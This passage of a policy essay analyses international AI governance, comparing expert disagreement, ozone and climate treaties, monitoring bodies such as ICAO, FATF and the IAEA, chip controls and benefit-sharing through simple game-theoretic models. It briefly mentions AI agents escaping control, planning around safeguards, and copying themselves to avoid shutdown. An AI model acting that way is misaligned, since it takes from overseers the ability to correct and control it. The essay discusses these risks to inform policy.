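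The scientific reports of 2026 contain much more about whether there is a danger than about where it starts. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that when the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report, Bengio said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. The panel's later brief on the Hugging Face incident leaves open whether present safeguards will work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them. Such findings make a threshold more plausible, but they do not show whether it is one generation of models away or ten, and there is no accepted unit for measuring the distance. Early warnings may also come too late or prove false, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out about the climate.

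Knowing where the threshold for catastrophe lies could help more with AI than with the climate, because a single leading developer might be able to cross an AI threshold alone. In the experiments, everyone's contributions add up, so each is a small part of the total. If both great powers knew exactly where the AI threshold was, and knew that crossing it would destroy whoever did so, neither would need a treaty to make it stop. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes the equivalent for the climate as nature herself enforcing the agreement. While the threshold's location remains uncertain, each step towards it brings a clear advantage and only a small additional risk, so a government can find every step worthwhile.

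Governments could instead set a limit by convention, such as a maximum score on a test for dangerous capabilities. A commission could help them choose a sensible one. But slightly exceeding the limit would not necessarily be disastrous for a state, so it would need monitoring and enforcement like any other rule.

### Ozone and climate

Governments signed the first ozone agreements before the science was settled, though advocates of a commission often cite the ozone layer as a case in which science led to agreement. Governments signed a general convention on ozone in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole over Antarctica. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators deliberately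 set the hole aside. They relied on models that predicted a gradual loss of ozone but disagreed about its size. Firm evidence that CFCs caused the hole came in March 1988, and in 1990 governments turned partial cuts into a complete phase-out.

Climate science was also incomplete when governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. The IPCC had reported two years earlier that emissions would certainly warm the planet, but that the warming so far might be natural. Countries did not accept much stronger obligations as the evidence became much stronger. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for developed countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target.

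The two treaties differed greatly in their costs and benefits. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared what each offered the United States. An official American analysis estimated that the CFC cuts would cost $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. For Kyoto, he used an economic model's estimates of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. The climate figures depend heavily on how one values future damage, and many later estimates of that damage are higher. Still, the contrast helps explain why the United States led the ozone negotiations but abandoned Kyoto. A few companies made most CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes, whereas every economy depended on fossil fuels. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the ozone treaty's trade restrictions also turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game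 in which each country wanted to join if others did.

Uncertainty was always present in the climate talks, but that alone does not prove it shaped them. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, observes that almost every international issue involves some uncertainty, so researchers must examine whether negotiators worried about it and chose terms because of it. By that standard, he finds that uncertainty explains Kyoto's flexible terms. Later changes that made the rules more flexible had more to do with countries protecting their interests and using their bargaining power.

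The ozone and climate cases differ in too many ways to show how much science contributes to agreement, but they do rule out the simple claim that governments cooperate once the science is settled and not before. Governments made a strong start on ozone before scientists had settled a central question, and they struggled to agree on climate change long after scientists had settled most of the central questions. The findings of 1988 probably did speed up the CFC phase-out, but by then governments already had a treaty, affordable alternatives and a reason to join.

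### Do experts change what states want?

The binding-obstacle test keeps each government's interests fixed while changing what the experts believe. The political scientist Peter Haas would object that interests and expert beliefs can't be separated. In his 1992 introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, he argued that governments facing a complicated technical problem often do not know what their interests are. They turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals who share values, beliefs about causes and a way of judging evidence. Its members explain the problem, propose policies and take jobs in ministries and international agencies, and in time they change what the governments want.

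Haas's best-known example is the 1970s plan to clean up the Mediterranean. Algeria at first thought pollution control would slow its industrial growth. It came to support the plan as marine scientists and environmental officials gained influence within its government. Haas similarly argued that atmospheric scientists and their allies in American agencies and the UN shaped the American position on ozone.

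His critics reply that interests determine which experts a government listens to. In a 1994 article, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta found that a country's vulnerability to the pollution and the cost of reducing it largely explained the country's position on ozone and acid rain. American and British officials had access to the same atmospheric research in 1987, but Britain, home to a major CFC producer, resisted deep cuts. It became a leading supporter of a phase-out soon after the evidence of 1988. By then its producer was also developing substitutes, so either the evidence or Britain's interests could explain the change.

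Haas's argument does limit the test, because a government that learned it was in danger might redefine its interests as well as recalculating its odds. But his mechanism requires experts who already agree about causes, and no group with such agreement represents the whole field on the most serious risks from AI.

### What AI experts disagree about

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI range from almost zero to almost one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave an average of 14.4 percent for the next hundred years, while prominent individuals have given figures from 10 percent to 99.9 percent. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because many experts do not say what period they mean, and "doom" can mean extinction, a lesser catastrophe or a permanent loss of human power. A commission could quickly resolve that part by asking everyone the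 same question.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain more of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. This correlation could arise because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety.

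*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a study of what informed people would still dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts on the subject. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, debated online and searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

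At the start, the median concerned participant saw a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement. One of the most useful questions for narrowing the gap was whether independent testers would find dangerous capabilities in AI, such as the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

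The two groups agreed about more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. They differed over how fast the world changes and how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, while the concerned participants gave more weight to reasoning about what a more intelligent competitor would do. These disagreements are much more about forecasts, and the methods behind them, than about established facts.

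Deciding how to respond to a forecast requires value judgments. One sceptic considered a 1 percent risk high, and another said that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of mass death should lead to the same policy. The simplified race model shows how very different probabilities could justify the same policy. If the concerned group's 20 percent replaces the 15 percent risk that the model assumes, a mutual pause is better than racing alone when a catastrophe is more than 1.5 times as bad as victory is good. With the sceptics' 0.12 percent, the catastrophe must be more than about 416 times as bad. A government that gave human survival enough weight would prefer the pause in both cases. The calculation is only an illustration, because the forecasts cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe by 2100 and not only a race, but it suggests that experts could remain far apart on the probability and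 still support the same agreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose these participants because they disagreed, so their views probably exaggerate the usual divide. Its larger panel of AI experts is more representative. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A commission that brought every expert to the same view would therefore leave much of the uncertainty, and the laboratory experiments suggest that uncertainty is what undermines cooperation.

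Shared evidence seems to change people's views when it concerns things they can soon measure. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the groups halved in nine months. But the scale measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous, and people who agree that a technology will transform the world can still disagree about whether to slow it down.

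### What governments object to

More governments than ever say they are concerned about AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised the subject at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. If scientific disagreement were preventing these governments from agreeing, we would expect it to appear in their arguments over the UN's scientific panel.

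The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. The United States did not ask for one, though on the same day it called for a vote on the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Six months later, the United States did demand a vote, on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, appealed to national sovereignty and said the UN should not stifle technologies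 that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also said that "we will not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel*, 2026).

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions. The UN's account gives no reasons for Paraguay's or Tunisia's position. The recorded objections concern who has authority over AI, who chooses the experts and who wins the competition, and none of them disputes a scientific claim about AI.

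Supporters also had distributive interests, which would remain even if every expert agreed on the science. China asked the panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a core issue. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, called for their fair inclusion in AI governance.

The votes are weaker evidence than they may seem, because in February the panel had not yet published anything to dispute. Governments may also have reasons other than the respectable ones they give in public. An American official who thought the dangers were exaggerated could have cited only sovereignty because that argument was enough.

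### A verdict for each issue

The American position provides a good case that scientific disagreement is the binding obstacle. In the earlier example, a confident leader prefers racing as long as it thinks a catastrophe would be less than about 1.8 times as bad as victory is good. If evidence persuaded it that the true figure was 5, the expected value of a race would fall almost to zero, while the pause would be worth 0.5. Inspectors could not produce that change. Leicht and Wilkinson and colleagues expect progress after a crisis for much the same reason, because a crisis also provides evidence, though it would be better to learn from a report.

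The opposing argument is that the evidence so far has not produced agreement. Researchers can show that AI agents sometimes escape control, but they can't yet say how much further development is safe, and a commission can't easily fill that gap. This uncertainty leaves room for each rival to develop AI a little further. Countries that accept the same reports also still disagree about access, authority and cost.

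The second case is stronger overall, though not equally so for every issue.

| Issue | Is expert disagreement the binding obstacle? | What would remain if experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition over frontier capability | Probably not alone, but it may be one of two locks | Mistrust, and the leader's confidence that it will win |
| Incompatible national rules | No | Each government's preference for its own rules |
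| Unequal access | No | The suppliers' reasons to withhold technology or charge for it |
| Under-supplied safety research | Only in part | The incentive to let others pay |
| Misuse through the least careful jurisdiction | In part, for governments that doubt the threat | Governments that lack the means to supervise AI, or profit from not doing so |

Misuse is the most promising issue for a commission because the disputed questions are narrower and researchers can test some of them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They expected the risk to rise substantially if language models passed certain capability tests. A government that accepts those forecasts knows which test results should worry it, and it has reason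 to protect its own citizens even if its rivals do nothing.

Stopping the frontier race would require stronger evidence, enough to persuade the leader that winning is dangerous and both sides that they are close to the danger. Even then, each side would need inspectors to verify whether the other had stopped.

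## What problems would a standard-setting and monitoring organization solve?

Ho and colleagues give a standards and monitoring organization two objectives, harmonizing national rules and monitoring compliance. They say that its emphasis should depend on the challenge it faces. To monitor compliance, the organization could send inspectors to check whether a rival had stopped racing. The two objectives correspond to different cooperation problems, and rational design theory predicts a different kind of body for each.

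### Agreeing on a rule and keeping to it

In the earlier example of a common test for dangerous capabilities, governments disagreed either about whose law the test should follow or about whether their own companies could skip it. Only the second dispute needs policing. In the first, if each of two governments values a shared test at 3 when it follows that government's own law, at 2 when it follows the other's, and separate tests at 0, neither gains by abandoning the test they agree on.

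But if the test delays every model by three months and the governments are competing to attract AI companies, each government gains by quietly waiving it for its own developers. Uncertainty about behaviour strengthens that incentive, because outsiders cannot easily see whether a regulator is enforcing the test.

| Design feature | Harmonizing rules | Preventing states from undercutting them |
|---|---|---|
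| Membership | Wide, since more members allow more trades (M3) | Open only to states that keep the rules, with benefits that outsiders do not get (M1) |
| Scope | Links that compensate states for changing their laws (S2) | Links that let members punish cheating in another market (S3) |
| Centralization | A forum and a small secretariat | A central body that gathers information and judges violations (C1, C4) |
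| Control | Extra weight for the largest markets (V2) | No state able to block a finding against itself |
| Flexibility | Room for national variations (F2) | Few exceptions, because an exception can hide cheating |

The last two entries on undercutting follow from the logic of enforcement, not from any of the 16 conjectures. M1 is a poor guide if following it excludes the state most tempted to cheat. A body can avoid this by admitting any state that meets its conditions, as long as membership is worth having.

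Having one body both set standards and monitor compliance can make the standards harder to agree on. James Fearon argued in 1998 that states bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last, because a bad deal will hurt them for longer. A government that might accept a foreign test as voluntary guidance may therefore fight it for years if inspectors will enforce it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separate systems for keeping nuclear material out of weapons and for making power stations safer, as Trevor Findlay describes in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies. The agency uses binding agreements and mandatory inspections to stop countries from diverting material to weapons, but relies on recommended standards, voluntary reports and visiting missions for safety. Governments strengthened the safety rules after the accidents at Chernobyl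 and Fukushima but still did not accept mandatory inspections. Findlay thinks the voluntary standards have improved states' performance, though states tend to agree only on what the least willing among them will accept.

### What three existing bodies check

Proposals for AI usually cite the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. They check different things, and the consequences of failing those checks vary even more.

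| Body | What it checks | Who does the checking | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Whether a state's laws and regulator meet aviation standards | ICAO's auditors | ICAO publishes the result, and other states may restrict the country's airlines |
| FATF | Whether a state has the recommended laws and whether they work | Officials from other member states | FATF lists the country publicly, and foreign banks treat its customers as risky |
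| IAEA | Whether nuclear material is where the state declared it to be | About 200 international inspectors | The agency can report the state to the UN Security Council |

ICAO's standards matter because countries with large aviation markets act on them. ICAO itself does not audit airlines and cannot punish anyone. The United States assesses for itself whether other countries meet the standards, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's rating. The penalty was moderate. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States, but they could not add new ones or have American partners sell seats on their planes under the partners' own codes. Mexico knew how to end the penalty, and American officials helped its regulator correct the faults. The United States restored the rating in September 2023.

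FATF has no legal status, yet about 200 economies have taken up its recommendations. The political scientist Julia Morse attributes much of its influence to banks. Since 2010, FATF has kept public "black" and "grey" lists of countries that fall short. To protect themselves, banks elsewhere charge customers from those countries more and delay their payments, without any government having to order it.

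The IAEA has by far the strongest means of detection. States declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks the declarations with inspections, seals, cameras, samples and satellite images. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991. The agency then negotiated a more intrusive agreement that states may choose to accept. Punishment is much weaker than detection. When the agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, the Council called on the country to comply but took no significant punitive action for years. Any permanent member can veto sanctions, so a state with a permanent member's support may escape them.

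ICAO and FATF get more from modest inspections than one would expect, because airlines need foreign airports and banks are wary of risky customers. ICAO, FATF and the IAEA all depend on agreement among powerful states, which mostly use them to discipline weaker ones. The treaty that made the IAEA's inspections compulsory exempts the five official nuclear powers. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to check each other's missiles, they negotiated separate treaties and sent their own inspectors. A limit on frontier AI between the United States and China might need a similar arrangement.

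### Why quick detection matters

Monitoring helps in a prisoner's dilemma because it shortens the time in which a state can profit from cheating. In the payoffs used earlier, a state gets 5 if it races while the other shows restraint, 3 if both show restraint, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. Suppose one state cheats, the other notices after *k* rounds, and both race from then on. Compared with mutual restraint, the cheating state gains 2 in each of the first *k* rounds and loses 2 in every later round.

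With a discount factor of *d*, the gains are worth 2(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) today and the losses 2*d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*). Cheating therefore brings no net gain if *d*ᵏ is at least 0.5. This requires a *d* of at least 0.5 if detection takes one round, about 0.71 if it takes two, and about 0.84 if it takes four. Slow detection can therefore cause an agreement to fail between states that are patient enough to keep it when cheating is detected quickly.

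This also changes the earlier example of a government whose effective discount factor was 0.45 a year because it saw a 50 percent chance of a decisive lead. The agreement would fail with annual checks. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, the agreement can hold as long as inspectors discover cheating within about ten months. If the government puts the chance at 90 percent, inspectors have only about three and a half months. Annual reports become less useful as governments expect AI to advance faster.

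Inspectors do not have to catch every violation. If they have a probability *q* of discovering cheating after each round, restraint can last when *d* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). This threshold is 0.5 if detection is certain and about 0.67 if inspectors have a one-in-two chance. However, this assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state, because false alarms would start races that nobody wanted.

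Computing power is the most promising thing to monitor in AI. Ho and colleagues point out that advanced development depends on large data centres, which should make major projects easier to track. Governments may still refuse inspections that could expose their secrets. Automated monitoring might check a training run without revealing its details, but states would first have to agree on the method. They struggled to reach this kind of agreement when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

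### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan for enforcing AI standards comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Robert Trager and Lewis Ho worked on both this plan and the 2023 proposal for four institutions, so the two are not independent. The plan adapts the aviation model and would work as follows:

1. States create an International AI Organization, which sets minimum safety standards for civilian AI with help from national regulators and companies.
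2. Each state puts the standards into law. In one version, it would license companies that train large models, the models themselves and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialized chips.
3. A national regulator supervises the companies. A state without the necessary staff can ask the international organization to do the technical work, but the state imposes any penalties.
4. The international organization examines the country's laws and its ability to enforce them. It then certifies the country, not individual companies.
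5. Certified countries refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell those countries chips, models and other inputs.

Leaving supervision to national regulators protects commercial and military secrets, because foreign inspectors do not need to see how a leading company trains its models, but it also weakens international oversight. A certificate shows that a country has a competent regulator, which is very useful if the danger is neglect. But if a government secretly wants its companies to cut corners, its competent regulator can help them hide it. The international organization would then need its own evidence, such as a register of chips, which Trager and colleagues treat as optional.

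In the repeated game, a state punishes a cheat by racing too, which harms everyone. Trade restrictions let states punish the cheat without racing. Suppose the other states keep their safety rules and shut the cheat out of their markets, which lowers its payoff by *S* in every round. The cheat then gets 5 per round until the others notice and 5 − *S* afterwards, so it gains nothing by cheating if *S* × *d*ᵏ is at least 2. A sanction with an *S* of 4 deters cheating as well as a return to racing does, but one with an *S* below 2 deters nobody, however quickly inspectors work.

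Sanctions also cost the states that impose them, so each would rather free-ride on the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified partner would lose its own certificate. States would then need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. A 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which the plan cites, offers some support. It found that treaties linked to trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims.

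The stricter version is also more fragile. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others might follow until only the weaker version, or nothing, remained.

### Would the sanctions hurt?

The plan's strongest source of leverage is the supply of advanced chips. Only a few countries make the chips and the equipment needed to produce them, so a cut-off could set back a country that wants to train large models. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms, which any number of people can copy, because a chip can be in only one place at a time.

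But the threat deters only if countries that comply can buy the chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying restricted chips but not sufficient, because governments already restrict them for other reasons. If China met every safety standard and the United States still refused to sell it the best chips, China would gain little in access to chips by complying. For the threat to work, the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to use chip controls against a rival. Haydn Belfield's proposal to pair an inspection agency with a separate chip agreement faces the same question of whether compliance would bring access.

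Controls on chips also become less effective over time. A country threatened with them has reason to build its own chip industry, and developers learn to get the same performance with less computing power. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 100 in two years and 10 in four. Controls can delay the spread of a given capability and may keep the newest capabilities scarce, but they cannot contain older ones for long.

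Models with open weights are harder still, because their developers publish the files that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can then run and alter them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

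A government can turn back planes from uncertified countries, but it can't stop a downloaded file at customs. Importers could demand records of which model went into each product, much as timber buyers trace wood to its forest. This might work for large companies with reputations to protect, but it would not affect a criminal who runs the model at home, and a developer who gives the model away would lose little from an import ban. The regime would therefore have to prevent the dangerous file from being published, and a single country outside it could undo everyone else's work by allowing publication. Near-universal coverage matters more than high standards among willing countries, as with other goods that depend on the weakest effort.

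Some states could also ignore the sanction. Mexico needed its American air routes, but it is hard to name a country that would downgrade the United States. American companies supply many of the models and chips that other certified countries would have to give up. China has a huge domestic market and has already had to plan for restrictions on chips. For either of them, *S* may well be below the gain from racing, especially if the government expects a decisive lead.

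The plan covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and did not want civilian rules to wait for it. A government that wanted to keep racing could move its most advanced work into a state project without breaking the rules.

Jurisdictional certification is best suited to preventing AI misuse through countries with lax oversight, because most countries depend on foreign markets and technology, many need help with supervision, and none gains a decisive lead by being lax. Certification could also keep medium-sized countries from weakening their rules to attract companies. It would not restrain the United States or China unless both already wanted it to. If they did, they could use it to reassure each other about their companies.

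### Slow standards, moving targets and reluctant members

AI may change before an international body finishes writing a standard for it. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, the governing council refers a proposal to a commission, whose technical panel drafts the standard. The commission reviews the draft, and two thirds of the council must approve it. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of member states object within three months. A state may still register a "difference" and follow its own rule, although other countries may later hold that against it. This process is a sensible way to harmonize rules among 193 states with different laws, but it would be a poor way to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model next month.

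Ho and colleagues suggest working with faster expert bodies and letting small groups of frontier or like-minded states deal with urgent risks first. Morse's account of financial regulation supports this. FATF and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, can revise their rules quickly partly because the rules are not treaties. But setting standards quickly through a small group can worsen the distribution problem, because the group tends to write rules that suit itself and countries that join later may resent them.

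It is also unclear which systems the organization should cover. Most uses of AI need no international supervision. Ho and colleagues would concentrate on advanced systems that pose global risks, but a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing any model whose training takes more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and expected to adjust the figure as methods improved. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times as high for its extra duties.

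Choosing a good threshold may require secret knowledge. If a company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the old threshold will miss that model, but disclosing the method to an international regulator could reveal it to rivals. Trager and colleagues propose a partial remedy modeled on the IAEA, which accepts intelligence from governments and restricts who can see it. A state could also recommend a threshold without explaining the technical reason, but other governments would have to take the recommendation on trust and might suspect that it was meant to hold back their own companies.

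States may see little reason to join. Poorer countries could gain free technical help, and exporters could gain a single set of rules for many markets. States could also be rewarded with access to advanced AI. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for countries with leading AI companies, as the IAEA does for states with advanced nuclear technology. These incentives would appeal to different states, so offering only one would probably leave important gaps in membership.

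An organization with universal membership can still struggle to agree on contentious costs. ICAO has kept aviation safety standards largely uniform for decades, but it could not easily settle who should pay for cleaner flights. Its scheme to limit airline emissions began with a voluntary phase, which China and Russia declined to join, arguing that the scheme's targets were unfair to developing countries. The European Union, which had lost patience with ICAO, threatened to apply its own scheme to foreign airlines.

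### What exists in 2026

Technical standards for AI come mainly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies vote on ISO's texts. In December 2023 the two organizations published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organization should manage its AI systems. Independent auditors can certify that a company follows it, which may help the company with customers abroad. But the certificate covers management and does not show that a particular model is safe. Neither organization can force a government to adopt the standard.

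The closest thing to an intergovernmental body for testing advanced AI is a network of national institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first of these in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) explains that these three did research, developed standards and encouraged cooperation, but had no regulatory powers. Unlike them, the EU's AI Office, which also takes part in the network, regulates the European market.

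The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government, it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, with Britain as coordinator. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes the members' joint work more exactly.

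Their joint work has focused on testing methods. One exercise examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Another tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, and they plan to work on agents next.

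*Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for independent evaluators who use existing automated tests. It explains how to choose a test, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. This is harmonization, and as expected, the advice is voluntary and carries no penalties. It also builds heavily on a document from the American standards agency, NIST. Members that adopt it don't have to write their own guidance, and American evaluators have less to change. The difference in benefits between members is small enough that nobody seems to have objected.

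Neither the standards bodies nor the network addresses undercutting. No member has to test a model before release, and the network does not check whether governments enforce their own rules. Even Britain's institute, the best known of them, has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that its early access to new models has come under threat. Pralle, Frei and colleagues report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026) that Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute. Creating more institutes will add people who can run the tests, but it will not require anyone to submit models for testing.

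The network's work could still help a future enforcement body, since inspectors cannot judge compliance without an agreed measure. The 2026 guidance covers only part of what they would need. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps someone do harm. Because it also leaves out how to interpret results, two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score for the same model and disagree about whether the model is safe to release, and neither would have power over the other's decision.

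## What problem would a benefit-sharing collaborative solve?

Certification backed by trade sanctions penalises states that reject safety rules. A benefit-sharing collaborative would instead offer states access to AI. This is mostly aid if the purpose is only to reach societies that developers neglect. But if access is a reward for accepting safety rules, the collaborative is bargaining over how states behave and needs to be a much stricter institution.

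### Help for countries the market neglects

Ho and colleagues argue that private developers may serve poorer countries badly. The developers' systems may not suit local languages, values or conditions, and may cost more than most people there can pay. Developers also limit how closely outsiders can work with a model so that nobody can copy it, and these limits rule out some socially valuable uses. A collaborative could pool money from its members and from development programmes to buy access, lower the price and pay for training and infrastructure.

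None of this requires the recipient to change a policy for anyone else's sake. If a rich government pays for an AI tutor in Amharic, Ethiopia gains and gives up nothing. But the donors face a cooperation problem among themselves, because each may want poorer countries to have useful AI but prefer that another donor pay for it. Recipients that share a language face a similar problem if each waits for a neighbour to pay for adapting a model to that language. A common fund helps with both problems. Under Conjecture V2, the largest donors would have the most votes. The fund would have little to enforce beyond honest accounts.

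Access to AI models alone may not achieve much. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, and about 600 million Africans have no electricity. Even a clinic with power and a good connection needs staff who can tell when a model's advice is wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore doubt that a collaborative would help underserved communities more than other development programmes. This probably varies by country. A medical model could help a great deal where people have phones but few doctors, but a village without electricity would need a power supply first.

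### When states pay and when they threaten

The bargain is meant for cases in which one state's behaviour harms others. *Situation Structure and Institutional Design* (Mitchell and Keilbach, 2001), one of the eight case studies that accompanied rational design theory, examines how the victims try to stop such harm. If every state both causes and suffers the harm, they can agree to mutual restraint, and each can answer a breach by resuming the behaviour. This doesn't work when the harm runs in one direction, since a country at the mouth of a river cannot send pollution back upstream. The victims then have to link the harm to some other issue. Mitchell and Keilbach expect strong victims to threaten the state responsible and weak victims to pay it.

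Their cases include whaling and pollution of the Rhine. The United States wanted other countries to stop whaling and could threaten to exclude their boats from American fishing grounds. This threat had lost most of its force against Japan by the late 1980s because American boats had taken over those grounds, leaving little access to withdraw. On the Rhine, the Netherlands could not coerce France into reducing the salt from its mines. In 1976, the two countries agreed with Germany and Switzerland to share the cost of reducing it, and France was to pay only 30 percent even though it was the polluter.

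Applied to AI, this reasoning casts some doubt on the collaborative. If criminals misused AI from a small state with lax supervision, strong countries would be among the victims, and strong victims usually make threats rather than offer rewards. In the frontier race, countries without frontier developers are exposed to risks that American and Chinese companies create. Those countries would have to offer the rewards, and most have little to give. The theory gives no reason in either case to expect strong states to reward weak ones.

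Powerful countries may still pay others to cooperate when threats would fail or do too much harm to the countries making them. Rich countries could not easily have forced India or China to give up CFCs, and the ozone treaty's fund helped to persuade them. A great power may also pay to attract partners away from a rival, but then it has a reason to ask as little of those partners as possible.

### What access has to be worth

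Suppose a state would gain benefits worth 6 a year by joining a safety regime, but joining would cost it 10 a year in supervision and lost business. The state refuses to join. If membership also brings access to advanced AI worth 5 a year, the state gains 1 overall and joins. But if it can already get 3 of that 5 from open models or a rival supplier, the offer adds only 2, and the state refuses again.

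| Offer | Benefit of the regime | Cost of the rules | What access adds | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 6 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| Access worth 5, with nothing available elsewhere | 6 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Access worth 5, with 3 available elsewhere | 6 | 10 | 2 | −2 |

The state joins only if the value of access, *A*, exceeds the value of what it can get without joining, *O*, by more than 4. Access must therefore be both valuable and excludable, meaning that the supplier can withhold it from states that refuse the rules. If everyone gets the same models anyway, *O* equals *A* and the offer is worth nothing.

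This uses issue linkage to address a distribution problem, as in conjecture S2. Conjecture S3 concerns enforcement, which is harder to achieve, because an offer just large enough to make a state join secures compliance only from the most patient governments. Once the state has joined, it could secretly ignore the rules and save the 10. Suppose inspectors discover this after a year and the collaborative expels the state, which then loses both the access and the regime's benefits. If access is worth 5 and nothing is available outside, the state gets 1 every year by complying or 11 once by cheating. It keeps the rules only if its discount factor is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. In general, the discount factor must be at least 10/(6 + *A* − *O*), so with nothing available outside, access would have to be worth 14 to lower the threshold to 0.5.

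The calculation assumes that the collaborative can revoke access, as a supplier can by switching off an online service. If it has handed over a model's files instead, an expelled state keeps the 5, which is better than the 1 it got for obeying, so it has no reason to comply.

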